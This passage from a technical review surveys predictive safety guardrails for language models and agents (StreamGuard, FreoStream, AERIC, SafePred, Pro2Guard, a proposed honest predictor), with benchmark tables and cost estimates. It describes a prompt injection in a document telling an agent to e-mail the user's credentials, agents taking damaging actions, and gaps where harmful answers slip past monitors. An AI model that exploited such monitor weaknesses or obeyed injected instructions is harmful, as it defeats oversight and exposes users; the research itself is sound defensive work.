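| Highest score, four models | 95.1% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Lowest score, four models | 82.5% | 8.6% | 4.1% |
| Average score, Llama 3 8B only | 93.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
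| Average score, Qwen2.5 7B only | 85.9% | 7.8% | 4.4% |

When the target is the lowest score among the sampled continuations, an opening counts as dangerous only if every continuation is harmful. This makes the guard behave more like a boundary detector, and it intervened on time much less often. When the target is the highest score, one harmful continuation out of 16 is enough to make the opening count as dangerous. An opening with a true risk of 0.1 would then get a high target 81% of the time, and false alarms rose accordingly.

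### Which models supply the continuations

The last two rows of the table show that the choice of model matters almost as much as the scoring rule. A guard trained only on Llama's continuations intervened on time in 93.8% of cases, compared with 85.9% for one trained only on Qwen's. Llama probably continued dangerous openings more readily, which would have raised the risk targets. A model trained without refusals would raise them so high that even a neutral first word would look dangerous after a harmful prompt. A very cautious model would recover from most bad openings, making them look safe.

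The risk of an opening depends on the model that will continue it, so neither guard is simply wrong. Suppose that after "Here is a general overview of", three of the four models continue harmfully 10% of the time and the fourth does so 90% of the time. StreamGuard would learn the average, 0.3, and pass the opening at a threshold of 0.5, which is right for the first three models and wrong for the fourth. It reads only text, so it can't identify which model wrote the opening, except perhaps by the style.

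Sampling continuations from a mix of models gives a guard that an operator can use with many targets, and this approach had the best average F1 score in Kavumba and colleagues' tests on whole answers. An operator with a single target model could instead sample the continuations from that model, as Huang and colleagues did with Qwen3-8B. The guard would then estimate the risk of that model's own continuations, but the operator would have to recheck the guard whenever the target changed. Kavumba and colleagues tested StreamGuard on fixed collections of answers, so their results don't show how well its forecasts fit any particular model.

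### FreoStream

A forecast can also cancel a false alarm. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind ForeSight) starts with the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream model, which may flag the word "overdose" in an answer about preventing overdoses. When it flags a token, a second version of the same model writes a short summary of how the answer will probably continue, reasons about the whole and gives its own verdict. The system blocks the answer only if both verdicts are "unsafe".

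To make the training examples, GPT-4o wrote summaries and safety reasoning for answers that the researchers had cut off at random points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the summaries with the real continuations, and the researchers discarded those that did not fit. They also trained the first detector further on the part of this material that improved its safety judgments. The table shows averages over four kinds of jailbreak and four sets of borderline prompts:

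| System | GPT-4o: attack success | GPT-4o: harmless prompts refused | DeepSeek-R1: attack success | DeepSeek-R1: harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 17.2% | 28.4% | 8.6% | 19.4% |
| Improved detector alone | 12.0% | 28.7% | 6.5% | 20.9% |
| FreoStream | 12.5% | 7.2% | 6.4% | 9.4% |

The second check removed about three quarters of the wrongful refusals for GPT-4o and more than half for DeepSeek-R1, with almost no effect on attack success. It can only cancel alarms, so it can't catch attacks the detector misses. The lower attack success comes from the improved detector.

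Wang and colleagues removed the summary and the reasoning together, so their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of predicting the continuation. A second model that reasoned only about the visible text might also have cancelled many of the false alarms. Wang and colleagues also don't report how closely the predicted summaries matched what GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 went on to write.

### AERIC

*AERIC* predicts whether harm will begin soon, rather than the risk of the whole answer. If harm starts at token o, the training label for token t is 1 when 0 ≤ o − t ≤ H, where H is the horizon. A small linear probe predicts this label from the target model's hidden states. A second probe detects signs of a safe, supportive answer, and a third measures whether the answer is drifting from the prompt in the direction that unsafe answers take. The system takes the first score, subtracts a weighted second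 score, adds a weighted third, and smooths the result over recent tokens.

On two test sets where the harm is often implicit, AERIC ranked harmful answers above safe ones somewhat more reliably than the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream did:

| Monitor | DiaSafety (conversations) | Harmful Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 68.3% | 82.2% |
| AERIC, first probe only | 68.4% | 68.7% |
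| AERIC, first and second probes | 69.9% | 84.3% |
| AERIC, all three | 71.4% | 85.8% |

Each figure is the chance that a random harmful answer gets a higher score than a random safe one. The first probe, which makes the forecast, does no better than Qwen3Guard-Stream on the first set and much worse on the second. The improvement on Harmful Advice comes mainly from recognising safe answers. These scores also come from the end of each answer, so they measure detection rather than advance warning.

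In a test of early warning with Qwen3-8B as the target, AERIC raised an alarm within 64 tokens on 64% of HarmBench's direct requests, which are openly harmful. Qwen3Guard-Stream did so on 11%. Most of AERIC's alarms came within the first eight tokens. But the test counted every alarm as a success, even if the answer was not going to be harmful. Qwen3-8B resisted most of the harmful prompts in Zhang and colleagues' study, so many of AERIC's alarms probably interrupted refusals, and Qwen3Guard-Stream may have been correct not to raise an alarm. AERIC's developers chose its threshold to keep alarms on safe text at or below 10%, but they measured this rate on their calibration data, not on the test prompts.

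### Answers that turn harmful later

Even a perfect forecast from the first few tokens gives only a probability. If 100 answers share the same harmless opening and ten of them later turn harmful, the right forecast is 0.1 for all 100. A gate with a threshold of 0.5 will pass them all, including the ten harmful ones, even though the forecast was correct. Lenin and colleagues describe a possible case in which a user asks a harmless question about a pesticide's toxicity and the answer drifts, several paragraphs in, into instructions for making the pesticide. The training labels can also miss such cases. Huang and colleagues cut off each sampled continuation at 512 tokens, so a continuation that would turn harmful after that point counts as safe.

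In most training and test data, few answers turn harmful late. In the first dataset Lenin and colleagues built for their guard, HaloGuard 2.0, only 3,122 of 144,721 harmful answers (2.2%) had any safe text before the harm. In the test of StreamGuard's timing, the harm began in the first sentence of 91% of the answers. A guard can do well on such data by judging only the prompt.

Lenin and colleagues found that their own guard, HaloGuard, had learned to judge the prompt instead of the answer. They tested it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one harmful, and it handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. It often flagged both refusals and harmful answers at the first token, before the answer had any content. They then trained it on another 106,043 answers designed around its errors. In half of the harmful ones, the harm began after the first token. This training raised its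 average F1 score on six benchmarks from 72.8 to 83.6 and reduced false positives by 38%. HaloGuard detects harm in the visible text, but a forecaster trained on similar data could have the same flaw, and a high risk score after three tokens would then reflect only the prompt.

StreamGuard's data make this shortcut easy to learn. Kavumba and colleagues sampled continuations only for unsafe prompts because, in their datasets, harmless prompts never led to unsafe answers. In FineHarm, harmless prompts led to only 160 of the 12,837 harmful answers. Training on such data gives a guard little basis for predicting harm from a prompt like the one about the thumbscrew in Hu and colleagues' study.

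The Sing Team's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, introduces SingStreamBench, a benchmark for late turns. Its 210 manually checked examples include refusals of harmful requests, harmful answers that follow a long harmless introduction, and lists of questions of which only one is dangerous. The report also introduces SingProbe, a small network that reads the target model's hidden states at every token and estimates whether the answer so far is unsafe. On FineHarm, SingProbe and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream both scored 95.5% at ranking harmful tokens above safe ones. On SingStreamBench, SingProbe scored 96.0% and Qwen3Guard-Stream 86.8%. The benchmark may have favoured SingProbe because the same team built both, but the drop for Qwen3Guard-Stream suggests that it has a weakness that ordinary test data don't reveal.

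The Sing Team also tested whether SingProbe's score can predict unsafe text before the model writes it. They took 500 openings that annotators had marked as safe, recorded the score at the last token and sampled eight continuations of each. Among the openings with the lowest scores, 2% of the continuations were unsafe. The share rose steadily with the score and reached 43% in the highest group, compared with 12% overall. The score therefore has some predictive value, although the team did not train SingProbe to forecast. Some of that value may again come from the prompt, since 350 of the openings came from examples with unsafe content and 150 from safe ones.

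Even in the highest group, more than half of the continuations were safe, so a gate that blocked all these answers would mostly block safe ones. A system could instead discard the risky text and let the model try again, as SafeSpec does. In a second experiment, the Sing Team took 16 safe openings that had led to both safe and unsafe answers and extended each in 24 ways by 64 tokens. Without selection, 76% of the answers that followed were unsafe. Dropping the half of the extensions with the highest SingProbe scores reduced this to 53%, about as low as a selection based on the actual outcomes could achieve. Dropping the highest-scoring 90% reduced it to 22%. The team deliberately chose unusually dangerous openings and simulated the selection on answers it had already sampled.

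## Predicting the effects of an agent's action before it runs

A system can discard risky text before anyone reads it, but it can't undo every action an agent has taken. A guardrail for an agent therefore has to decide whether to allow an action before it runs, often from a command that looks harmless. In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe an agent setting up a Python project. The agent might change the computer's main version of Python to get the code running. This looks like a routine upgrade and solves the immediate problem, but other important software depends on the old version, and repairing the damage could mean reinstalling the whole system.

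The same command can also have different effects in different places. Deleting a folder called "old" does no harm if a backup exists, but it may destroy the only copy of someone's work if none does. A classifier that reads only the command can't distinguish these cases. The guardrail has to estimate the probability of harm from both the proposed action a and the current state s of the computer or other environment:

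R(s, a) = P(harm, now or later | the agent takes action a in state s)

### Two kinds of prediction

A guardrail can predict what the agent will do next, or what will happen if a proposed action runs. Only the first predicts the model's own output, as in the earlier sections. The second starts from a command the agent has already written and needs a world model, which predicts how an environment changes in response to an action. Forecasts over many steps need both kinds of prediction, because the outcome also depends on the agent's later actions.

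Pro2Guard, described below, makes the first kind of prediction, and SafePred mainly makes the second. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026; not the group behind Latent Guard) lists other systems of the second kind. For example, SeerGuard predicts what a phone's screen will show after an action and assesses the risk, while SafeMCP looks ahead to decide which tools an agent may use. ToolEmu (2023), an earlier, related system, tested agents in advance rather than checking live actions. It used a language model to generate the responses of imaginary tools, so that researchers could look for dangerous behaviour without running real ones.

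### SafePred

Chen and colleagues built SafePred for agents that operate a computer through clicks and keystrokes. Its world model is an ordinary language model with special instructions.

1. Before the task, a language model turns safety documents into a list of rules. The system adds a general rule that actions must serve the user's task.
2. When the agent proposes an action, the world model receives it along with a description of the screen, the task, the agent's plan, its recent steps and the rules.
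3. The world model describes how the screen will change and how the action will affect the task in the long run. It then lists any rules the action would break.
4. The system converts the violations into a risk score. In the published examples, it blocks actions that score above 0.7.
5. After a block, the world model explains the problem and suggests an alternative. The agent revises its plan and proposes another action.

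In one example, a user wanted the agent to set tab stops in a document. The document contained a request for AI agents to e-mail the user's login credentials to an assistant. The agent proposed a series of clicks and keystrokes to open Gmail, fill in an address and press Ctrl+Enter. None of these steps is dangerous in itself, but the world model predicted that together they would send an e-mail to an outsider and might disclose sensitive information. The action scored 0.8, so the system blocked it and told the agent to ignore the request. The agent then proposed opening the Format menu, which scored 0, and the system let it proceed.

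A guard that only compared the action with the task might also have blocked this e-mail. The Python upgrade is a better case for prediction because it does serve the task.

SafePred sometimes predicts the agent's behaviour as well. In another example, the agent was about to run a script that needs an administrator's password. The world model predicted that the agent would type the word "password" at the prompt, and the system blocked the action.

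Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with a GPT-4o agent on two benchmarks. OS-Harm contains desktop tasks, some with injected instructions and some designed to elicit careless behaviour. WASP places injected instructions on websites. The main competitor, HarmonyGuard, checks actions against rules without predicting their consequences. Both guardrails ran on the same model, Qwen3-Max.

| Guardrail | OS-Harm: rules followed | OS-Harm: tasks completed | WASP: rules followed | WASP: tasks completed |
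|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| Rules in the agent's prompt | 92.0% | 17.0% | 89.3% | 61.9% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

The percentages are based on 100 tasks in OS-Harm and 84 in WASP, so SafePred followed the rules in six more tasks than HarmonyGuard on OS-Harm and four more on WASP. Its lead in completed tasks is larger, especially on WASP.

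Delayed harm is the main reason to predict an action's effects, but the evidence on it is thin. Chen and colleagues selected 44 OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, such as insecure code. The agent followed the rules in 41 of them without any guardrail, in 41 with HarmonyGuard and in all 44 with SafePred. It also followed the rules in all 44 with a generic safety prompt, but completed only one of the tasks.

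In a separate test, several guardrails labelled each step of recorded WASP runs as safe or unsafe. SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%. Prediction hardly improved accuracy, so much of SafePred's advantage in completed tasks probably comes from the advice it gives after a block. Its general rule also leads it to block actions that are useless but not harmful, such as an agent repeatedly clicking the same bookmark button.

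### Pro2Guard

Pro2Guard, by Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), learns how an agent usually behaves from records of its earlier runs. (A later version is called ProbGuard, but it is a different system from Huang and colleagues' ProbGuard, which reads token probabilities.)

An expert chooses a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on, whether a household robot is in the kitchen and whether the robot has been away too long. Each combination of these facts is a state. Pro2Guard counts how often the agent moved from each state to each other state in the records. It adds one to the count of every possible move, so that unrecorded moves don't get a probability of zero, and then turns the counts into probabilities. It uses these to calculate the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state, and intervenes if this falls below a threshold.

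Suppose that when the stove is on and the robot is in the kitchen, the robot's next move is to finish and switch the stove off 80% of the time and to leave the room 20% of the time. Once away, it returns 70% of the time and stays away too long 30% of the time. If k and a are the probabilities of an eventual violation from the kitchen and from outside it, then:

k = 0.2 × a

a = 0.3 + 0.7 × k

The solution is k ≈ 0.07 and a ≈ 0.35, so the probability of staying safe is 0.93 in the kitchen and 0.65 outside it. With a threshold of 0.9, the monitor would intervene when the robot leaves, before it breaks the rule. In Wang, Poskitt and colleagues' own stove example, the estimate of 0.86 is below the threshold of 0.9, so the system adds a warning to the agent's prompt, and the agent can turn off the stove before it leaves.

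They tested Pro2Guard on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini:

| Response to a low estimate | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warn the agent, threshold 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stop the agent, threshold 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent, threshold 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented nearly all unsafe runs, but also most of the useful work. Warning the agent prevented more unsafe runs and preserved more useful work than stopping it at the lower threshold, presumably because the agent could often correct its plan and continue.

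These estimates came from only 30 runs per task. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that the household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs for a formal guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the estimated probability is within 0.1 of the true one. The guarantee would also assume that the agent's next move depends only on its current state. An agent following an injected instruction gets the same estimate as one following its user if the chosen facts are the same. If a developer replaces the underlying model, the old records no longer describe the agent in use.

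The household results include no separate false positive rate. A simulated driving test used a driver that combined neural networks with hand-written control rules and had no language model. In that test, the monitor raised no false alarms at a threshold of 0.3, but its false positive rate was 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7, so a threshold that works in one setting can be useless in another.

### Whether the predictions make agents safer

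Zhao and colleagues tested the general approach with newer models. In one version, consulting a world model was optional for the agent. In a stricter version, the world model checked proposed actions and the system blocked any judged too risky. The table compares the stricter version with one that used no prediction. Office-type digital tasks are scored from 0 to 100.

| Agent | Digital tasks: safety score | Digital tasks: completion score | Household tasks completed safely |
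|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

Blocking improved the safety score of all four agents on digital tasks, but only Gemini completed more household tasks safely. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. When consulting the world model was optional, GPT-5.6-Terra never did so on household tasks, yet its share of safe completions fell from 27.5% to 22.0%.

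Zhao and colleagues tested whether the content of the predictions mattered by altering it for the Qwen agent on digital tasks. Replacing the real predictions with irrelevant content raised the safety score by 3.5 points but lowered the completion score by 10.5. Inverted predictions gave a safety score of 90.1 and a completion score of only 13.7. The safety score is misleading on its own because an agent that gets very little done also breaks few rules.

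They also ran each proposed action in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, and gave the guardrail the observed result instead of a prediction. The safety score was 84.7, about the same as the 85.1 with predictions. More accurate predictions of the next step would therefore probably not have helped this agent much. Such guardrails may help partly just by interrupting the agent and making it reconsider.

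### How errors grow over several steps

A world model can look further ahead by using each prediction as the starting point for the next. If each step is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, a ten-step prediction will be entirely right about 60% of the time, and a twenty-step prediction about 36%. Real errors are not independent, because a wrong prediction gives the next one a false starting point. Many errors, however, don't affect safety.

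SafePred avoids this chain by having its world model describe the long-term effect directly from the current state. This removes the intermediate errors, but the agent's later actions and the contents of websites it hasn't opened yet remain uncertain.

Zhao and colleagues tested both approaches on recorded runs, with seven models as predictors. Each model predicted whether an action up to six steps ahead would be risky, which required anticipating the agent's behaviour as well as its effects. Several models identified a much smaller share of the risky actions beyond the first step, although their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable. Accuracy can stay high despite such failures when most actions are safe. If five actions in 100 are risky, a model that flags one of those five and nothing else is 96% accurate but misses 80% of the risky actions.

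A guardrail can limit how much its prediction errors grow by checking again before every action, because each check starts from the real state of the environment. This works if the agent can still change course once the danger is visible. It doesn't help with the Python upgrade, where the first action does the damage and the consequences appear later. A guardrail therefore needs long forecasts most when an action is irreversible, though these forecasts are the least reliable.

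### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

SafePred's world model is an ordinary language model, so its risk estimates could be dishonest if training had given it goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate predictor that learns only to estimate how likely statements are to be true. Its training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it learns to explain what people write instead of imitating them. Training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit behind the project, proposes using this predictor as a guardrail for other AI systems in its statement *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

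People first specify a harmful event H. The predictor then estimates the probability of H if the system takes an action and if it holds back. Giving an answer counts as an action. For an answer in context c, the guardrail calculates:

Δ = logit P(H | c, answer released) − logit P(H | c, answer withheld)

Negative values count as zero. The logit, or log-odds, of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). If Δ reaches a threshold α, the system withholds the answer. This is a prediction of the second kind, because the answer already exists and the guardrail estimates its effect.

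Log-odds make the rule sensitive to relative increases in small risks. If releasing an answer raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.2%, Δ is about 0.69. If it raises it from 30% to 40%, Δ is about 0.44. A threshold of 0.5 would block the first answer and release the second, although the second adds a hundred times as much risk. Operators would need a much lower threshold where the risk is already high.

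The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose use would raise the risk of H too far even with the guardrail in place:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

To define R, Bengio and colleagues group untrained predictors by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any such group, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. The inequality follows almost directly from these definitions, so the safety argument depends on whether C and R are really small. It rests on these assumptions:

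- Serious harm requires many coordinated errors, or very large ones, so dangerous predictors are rare.
- Training does not favour the dangerous predictors by accident. Bengio and colleagues consider this plausible because nothing in the training rewards real-world effects.
- Nobody has arranged the data or the predictor's initial assumptions to steer it towards harm.
- Withholding an answer or action is the safe choice. This may be false for an agent in the middle of a task that is dangerous to abandon.
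- Even with an ideal predictor, the answers that pass the guardrail do not add up to an unacceptable risk.

The last assumption is hard to satisfy. If the threshold is 0.1 and each of 100 answers raises the log-odds of harm by 0.09, the guardrail would release them all. If those increases add up, a risk of 0.01% becomes 45%.

To show how rare dangerous predictors might be, Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot whose guardrail would have to make 10,000 wrong approvals before the specified harm occurred. If each error had an independent probability of 1%, the chance of making them all would be 10 to the power of −20,000. They note that the theorem doesn't assume independence. A predictor that misjudges one manipulative reply may well misjudge thousands of similar ones, so the real probability could be vastly higher.

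The proposal remains untested as a whole. Bengio and colleagues leave empirical validation to future work and say that neither C nor R can be calculated directly in practice. Experiments could disprove the claim that dangerous predictors are rare by finding many of them, but experiments alone could not prove it. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as still under construction.

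Even if the argument holds, it covers only the danger that the predictor develops hidden goals. It doesn't cover unintentional errors, deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. A predictor without hidden goals could still approve the wrong action because it has too little information, and a single wrong approval can let an agent delete a company's only database.

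## What prediction costs in time and computing

A gate can save all the computing an answer would need, but only on the requests it blocks, while the prediction has to run on every request. Users mainly notice the delay before the first word appears. The operator also has to supply the total computing for each request and the memory for any extra models. These measures can differ widely. For example, a system that runs 20 small jobs in parallel may finish in a second, but it still uses the computing of all 20.

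### When a draft gate is cheaper than an output guard

Let d be the cost of writing and judging the drafts, g the cost of a full answer, j the cost of running an output guard, and q the share of requests that the gate blocks. The average cost per request is then:

Draft gate: d + (1 − q)g

Output guard: g + j

The draft gate is cheaper when:

d < qg + j

Suppose the drafts take 1 second and the output guard takes 0.4 seconds. If a full answer takes 10 seconds, the gate has to block more than 6% of all requests to save time. If a full answer takes 100 seconds, the threshold drops to 0.6%. The rule also works for computing or money, as long as d, g and j are in the same unit.

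The rule counts every block as a saving, even when the request was harmless. In the earlier example, the gate blocks 80 of the 100 harmful requests and 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones, or 2.08% of all requests. With 100-second answers, qg + j is 2.48 seconds, more than the 1 second the drafts take, so the gate appears to save time. Without the blocks on harmless requests, qg + j is only 0.48 seconds, and the gate takes more time than it saves.

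The rule also assumes that blocked requests would have received answers of ordinary length. The target model would have refused many of them in a sentence or two, which takes little time. If the blocked requests would have taken an average of only 2 seconds, the gate in the example would need to block 30% of all requests to break even.

### Measured times for the draft gate

Cai and colleagues timed their draft gate on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor. The gate took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds on the attacks it blocked. Llama Guard 2 took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds when it read only the prompt. As an output guard, it could run only after the target model had answered, which brought the total to as much as 8.8 seconds with Phi-3-medium and over 334 seconds with Qwen1.5-72B. The draft gate reduced the time by 97% for Llama-3-70B and by 95% overall.

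These averages include only attacks that each guard correctly blocked. In those cases the target model never has to answer, so the draft gate saves as much time as it can. On ordinary traffic, the draft gate can be slower than the output guard. With 10-second answers, the same d and j as before, and 1% of requests blocked, the draft gate takes 10.9 seconds per request and the output guard takes 10.4.

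The baseline was also slow. Cai and colleagues limited answers to 1,024 tokens when they built their collection of attacks. If the same limit applied here, 334 seconds is about a third of a second per token. Kavumba and colleagues measured 0.099 seconds per token for Llama-3-70B with the same software library on two newer H100 processors, and they expect specialised serving software to be faster. With a 10-second answer, the gate would still reject an attack about 90% sooner than an output guard, but would save about 9 seconds instead of several minutes.

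Cai and colleagues report that the gate increased response time by 0.59% for harmless prompts. They give no table for this figure. If it is the gate's 0.4 to 1.4 seconds divided by the time for a full answer, the answers must have taken about 70 to 240 seconds. On a service that answers in 10 seconds, a one-second gate would add 10%.

The draft gate has a clearer advantage in the delay before the first word. If an output guard checks only the finished answer, the user sees nothing until the whole answer is written, which takes 10.4 seconds in the example. With a draft gate, the user waits 1 second plus the usual time for the target to start, and can then read the answer as the model writes it. An operator might accept more total computing for a shorter wait.

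### The judge does most of the work

A short delay can involve a lot of computing. As a common rule of thumb, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. If a 70-billion-parameter target reads a 200-token prompt and writes a 500-token answer, it processes 700 tokens, which takes about 98 trillion operations.

Now suppose a 125-million-parameter model writes 20 drafts of 100 tokens each. This takes only about half a trillion operations. But the judge, which has 8 billion parameters, reads the prompt with each draft. That comes to 6,000 tokens and 96 trillion operations, so checking the request takes about as much arithmetic as answering it.

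This example uses invented lengths, and the count overstates the gate's share of processor time because a processor handles tokens much faster when a model reads them in parallel than when it writes them one by one. Still, the draft model's small size is a poor guide to how much time and computing the gate uses.

An operator could reduce the computation by having the judge store its intermediate results for the prompt and reuse them for every draft. The judge would then process 2,200 tokens instead of 6,000, which would cut the number of operations from 96 trillion to about 35 trillion. Without this reuse, using five drafts instead of 20 would cut the number to 24 trillion, with little effect on the miss rate at Cai and colleagues' main threshold.

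They also suggest stopping the drafts early once there are signs of harm, which would help much less on ordinary traffic. If all 20 drafts are unsafe, the judge can stop after the four needed for a block. If all are safe, it has to read 17 before it can rule out a block. Stopping early therefore saves only 15% of the judging on harmless requests, which are most of the traffic. Judging the drafts one after another would also take longer than judging them together.

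### What a preview adds

Answer-Then-Check needs no second model, but the target has to write its preview and safety analysis before the user sees anything. Cao and colleagues measured the average length of the output and the running time on two H100 processors, using harmful requests from StrongREJECT and mathematics problems from MATH500:

| Model and version | Harmful: tokens | Harmful: time | Mathematics: tokens | Mathematics: time |
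|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 538 | 190 s | 834 | 80 s |
| With Answer-Then-Check | 398 | 27 s | 1,124 | 91 s |
| With the adaptive variant | 421 | 29 s | 712 | 70 s |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 643 | 177 s | 550 | 58 s |
| With Answer-Then-Check | 462 | 46 s | 911 | 77 s |
| With the adaptive variant | 435 | 27 s | 600 | 62 s |

The times must be totals for a whole test set, because no 7-billion-parameter model on this hardware takes 58 seconds to write 550 tokens. The processors work on many answers at once, so a few very long answers can delay the whole run. Once jailbroken, the original Qwen model often wrote until it reached the maximum length, which explains why Answer-Then-Check cut its time on harmful requests by 74% but its tokens by only 28%. The token counts are therefore a better guide to computing than the times.

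On the mathematics problems, Qwen wrote 361 more tokens per answer with the check, an increase of 66%. Kavumba and colleagues timed an 8-billion-parameter model at 9.8 milliseconds per token. At that speed, 361 tokens take about 3.5 seconds, during which the user sees nothing. Qwen's total running time rose by a third, but that figure does not measure this wait.

The check saves 181 tokens on each harmful request and adds 361 on each mathematics problem. If other harmless requests behave like the mathematics problems, the check reduces the total number of tokens only when more than about two thirds of all requests are harmful. The result is the same for Llama. The share of harmful requests to a public service is far smaller, so the operator has to accept using more tokens for the sake of safety.

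The adaptive variant, which skips the preview for ordinary questions, avoids most of this extra computing. It adds 50 tokens to Qwen's mathematics answers and breaks even when about 19% of requests are harmful. With Llama, it wrote less than the original model. Cao and colleagues explain that this is because the original often repeated meaningless text up to the length limit, a fault the variant fixes. However, the variant also let through more attacks of some kinds, as an earlier section described.

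Asking the target for a one-word forecast takes less computing than a preview. The target reads the prompt once more, which takes 28 trillion operations in the 70-billion-parameter example, and then writes a single token. If the forecast question comes after the user's request, the target can reuse its stored results for the request when it answers the user.

### Probes and early tokens

A probe on the target's hidden states adds almost no computing, because the target produces those states anyway. Wang and colleagues report that ForeSight takes less time and fewer operations than the methods they compared it with. This is plausible, because its small neural network took only 648 numbers as input in one test. If that network had a layer of 1,000 units, it would need about 1.3 million operations. A guard with 8 billion parameters needs 3.2 trillion operations to process a 200-token prompt.

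A probe saves less on blocked requests than a draft gate does, because the target must read the whole prompt before the probe can run. In the 70-billion-parameter example, this reading takes 28 of the 98 trillion operations but much less than 28% of the time.

Chiniya and colleagues' gradient method uses the target's internals but still takes a lot of computation, because it has to process the prompt forwards and backwards with each of two possible openings. A backward pass takes about twice as many operations as a forward one, so the check takes about as much computation as reading the prompt six times. It also needs extra memory to store the intermediate results used to calculate the gradients.

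The speed of a gate that reads the first few tokens of an answer depends on the speed of the target model. The 8-billion-parameter version of ProbGuard processed 1,000 cases in 36.4 seconds, compared with 76.9 seconds for GPT-Safeguard, an open guard model from OpenAI. A 0.6-billion-parameter version, also built by Huang and colleagues, took 12.8 seconds and used 3.32 gigabytes of memory. Its average squared error was 0.0218, compared with 0.0141 for the larger version, so an operator with little memory loses some, but not most, of the accuracy by using it.

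A single user may wait longer than the average of 36 milliseconds per case if the system processes many cases together. The average also excludes the time the target takes to write the ten tokens that the guard examines. This takes about 0.1 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter target and 1 second for a 70-billion-parameter one, at the speeds Kavumba and colleagues measured. If the gate passes the answer, the user sees all ten tokens at once, so they are not wasted.

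Training such a guard takes time and computing, but only once. If Huang and colleagues sampled their 16 continuations at every length from 5 to 15 tokens for all 3,000 training prompts, one target model had to generate 528,000 continuations. GPT-5 took 2,148 seconds to judge 1,000 answers in their test, so judging all the continuations at that rate would have taken 13 days. Their own judge took 4.9 seconds per 1,000 answers and would have finished in about 43 minutes.

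StreamGuard's developers tested how many openings of each answer they needed to label, using 16 continuations per opening. In the main version, they labelled each of the first 64 tokens of a long answer and then at least every second token. In a sparser version, they labelled the first token and then every eighth. For a 500-token answer, this cuts the number of continuations from at least 4,500 to about 1,000. The average F1 score on whole answers stayed at 81.9, and the false positive rate rose from 4.5% to 4.6%.

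### Keeping up with the target

StreamGuard makes a decision at every token, so it has to be at least as fast as the target. Kavumba and colleagues timed seven versions on H100 processors, starting from 1,024 tokens of existing text and averaging over the next 1,024. The smallest, with 0.3 billion parameters, took 2.4 milliseconds per decision, and the largest, with 8 billion, took 9.5. They divide the guard's time per decision, r, by the target's time per token, t:

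ρ = r / t

If ρ is below 1, the decision to stop arrives before the next token appears. If ρ is between 1 and 2, about one extra token reaches the user. The largest guard keeps up easily with a 70-billion-parameter target (ρ = 0.10) but only just keeps up with an 8-billion-parameter one (ρ = 0.97).

These are averages, and with a ρ of 0.97, even a slight slowdown in the guard can let another token through. A faster target also makes the ratio worse, and ρ would rise to 1.94 if faster software doubled the target's speed without affecting the guard.

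The calculation counts only the tokens that appear after the decision. StreamGuard stops an answer after two high forecasts in a row, so if the service displays each token immediately, the user has already seen the two tokens that triggered the stop. An operator can avoid this by holding each token until the guard has checked it. The guard and the target can run at the same time, so this adds only a few milliseconds of delay as long as ρ is below 1.

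A guard that keeps up with the target can still use a lot of computing. An 8-billion-parameter streaming guard reads every token as the target writes it, which roughly doubles the computing for an 8-billion-parameter target and adds about 11% for a 70-billion-parameter one. An output guard that reads the finished answer in one pass performs the same number of operations but processes the tokens in parallel. At 9.5 milliseconds per decision, the streaming guard runs for almost 5 seconds during a 500-token answer.

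### The methods compared

The next table applies these figures to an example with a 200-token prompt, a 500-token answer and a 70-billion-parameter target. The delay is the extra time before the user sees the first word. The memory is what the weights of additional models take up, at two bytes per parameter.

| Check | Extra delay | Extra operations (trillions) | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input guard, 8 billion parameters | 0.3–0.4 s | 3 | 16 GB |
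| Draft gate, 20 drafts | 0.4–1.4 s | 97 | 16 GB |
| One-word forecast by the target | One more reading of the prompt | 28 | None |
| Answer-Then-Check | 36 s | 51 | None |
| Probe after the first token | Up to 0.1 s | Under 0.001 | Almost none |
| ProbGuard, 8 billion, after ten tokens | 0.9 s | 3 | 16 GB |
| StreamGuard, 8 billion, each token held | 0.01 s | 11 | 16 GB |
| Output guard, 8 billion | 50 s | 11 | 16 GB |

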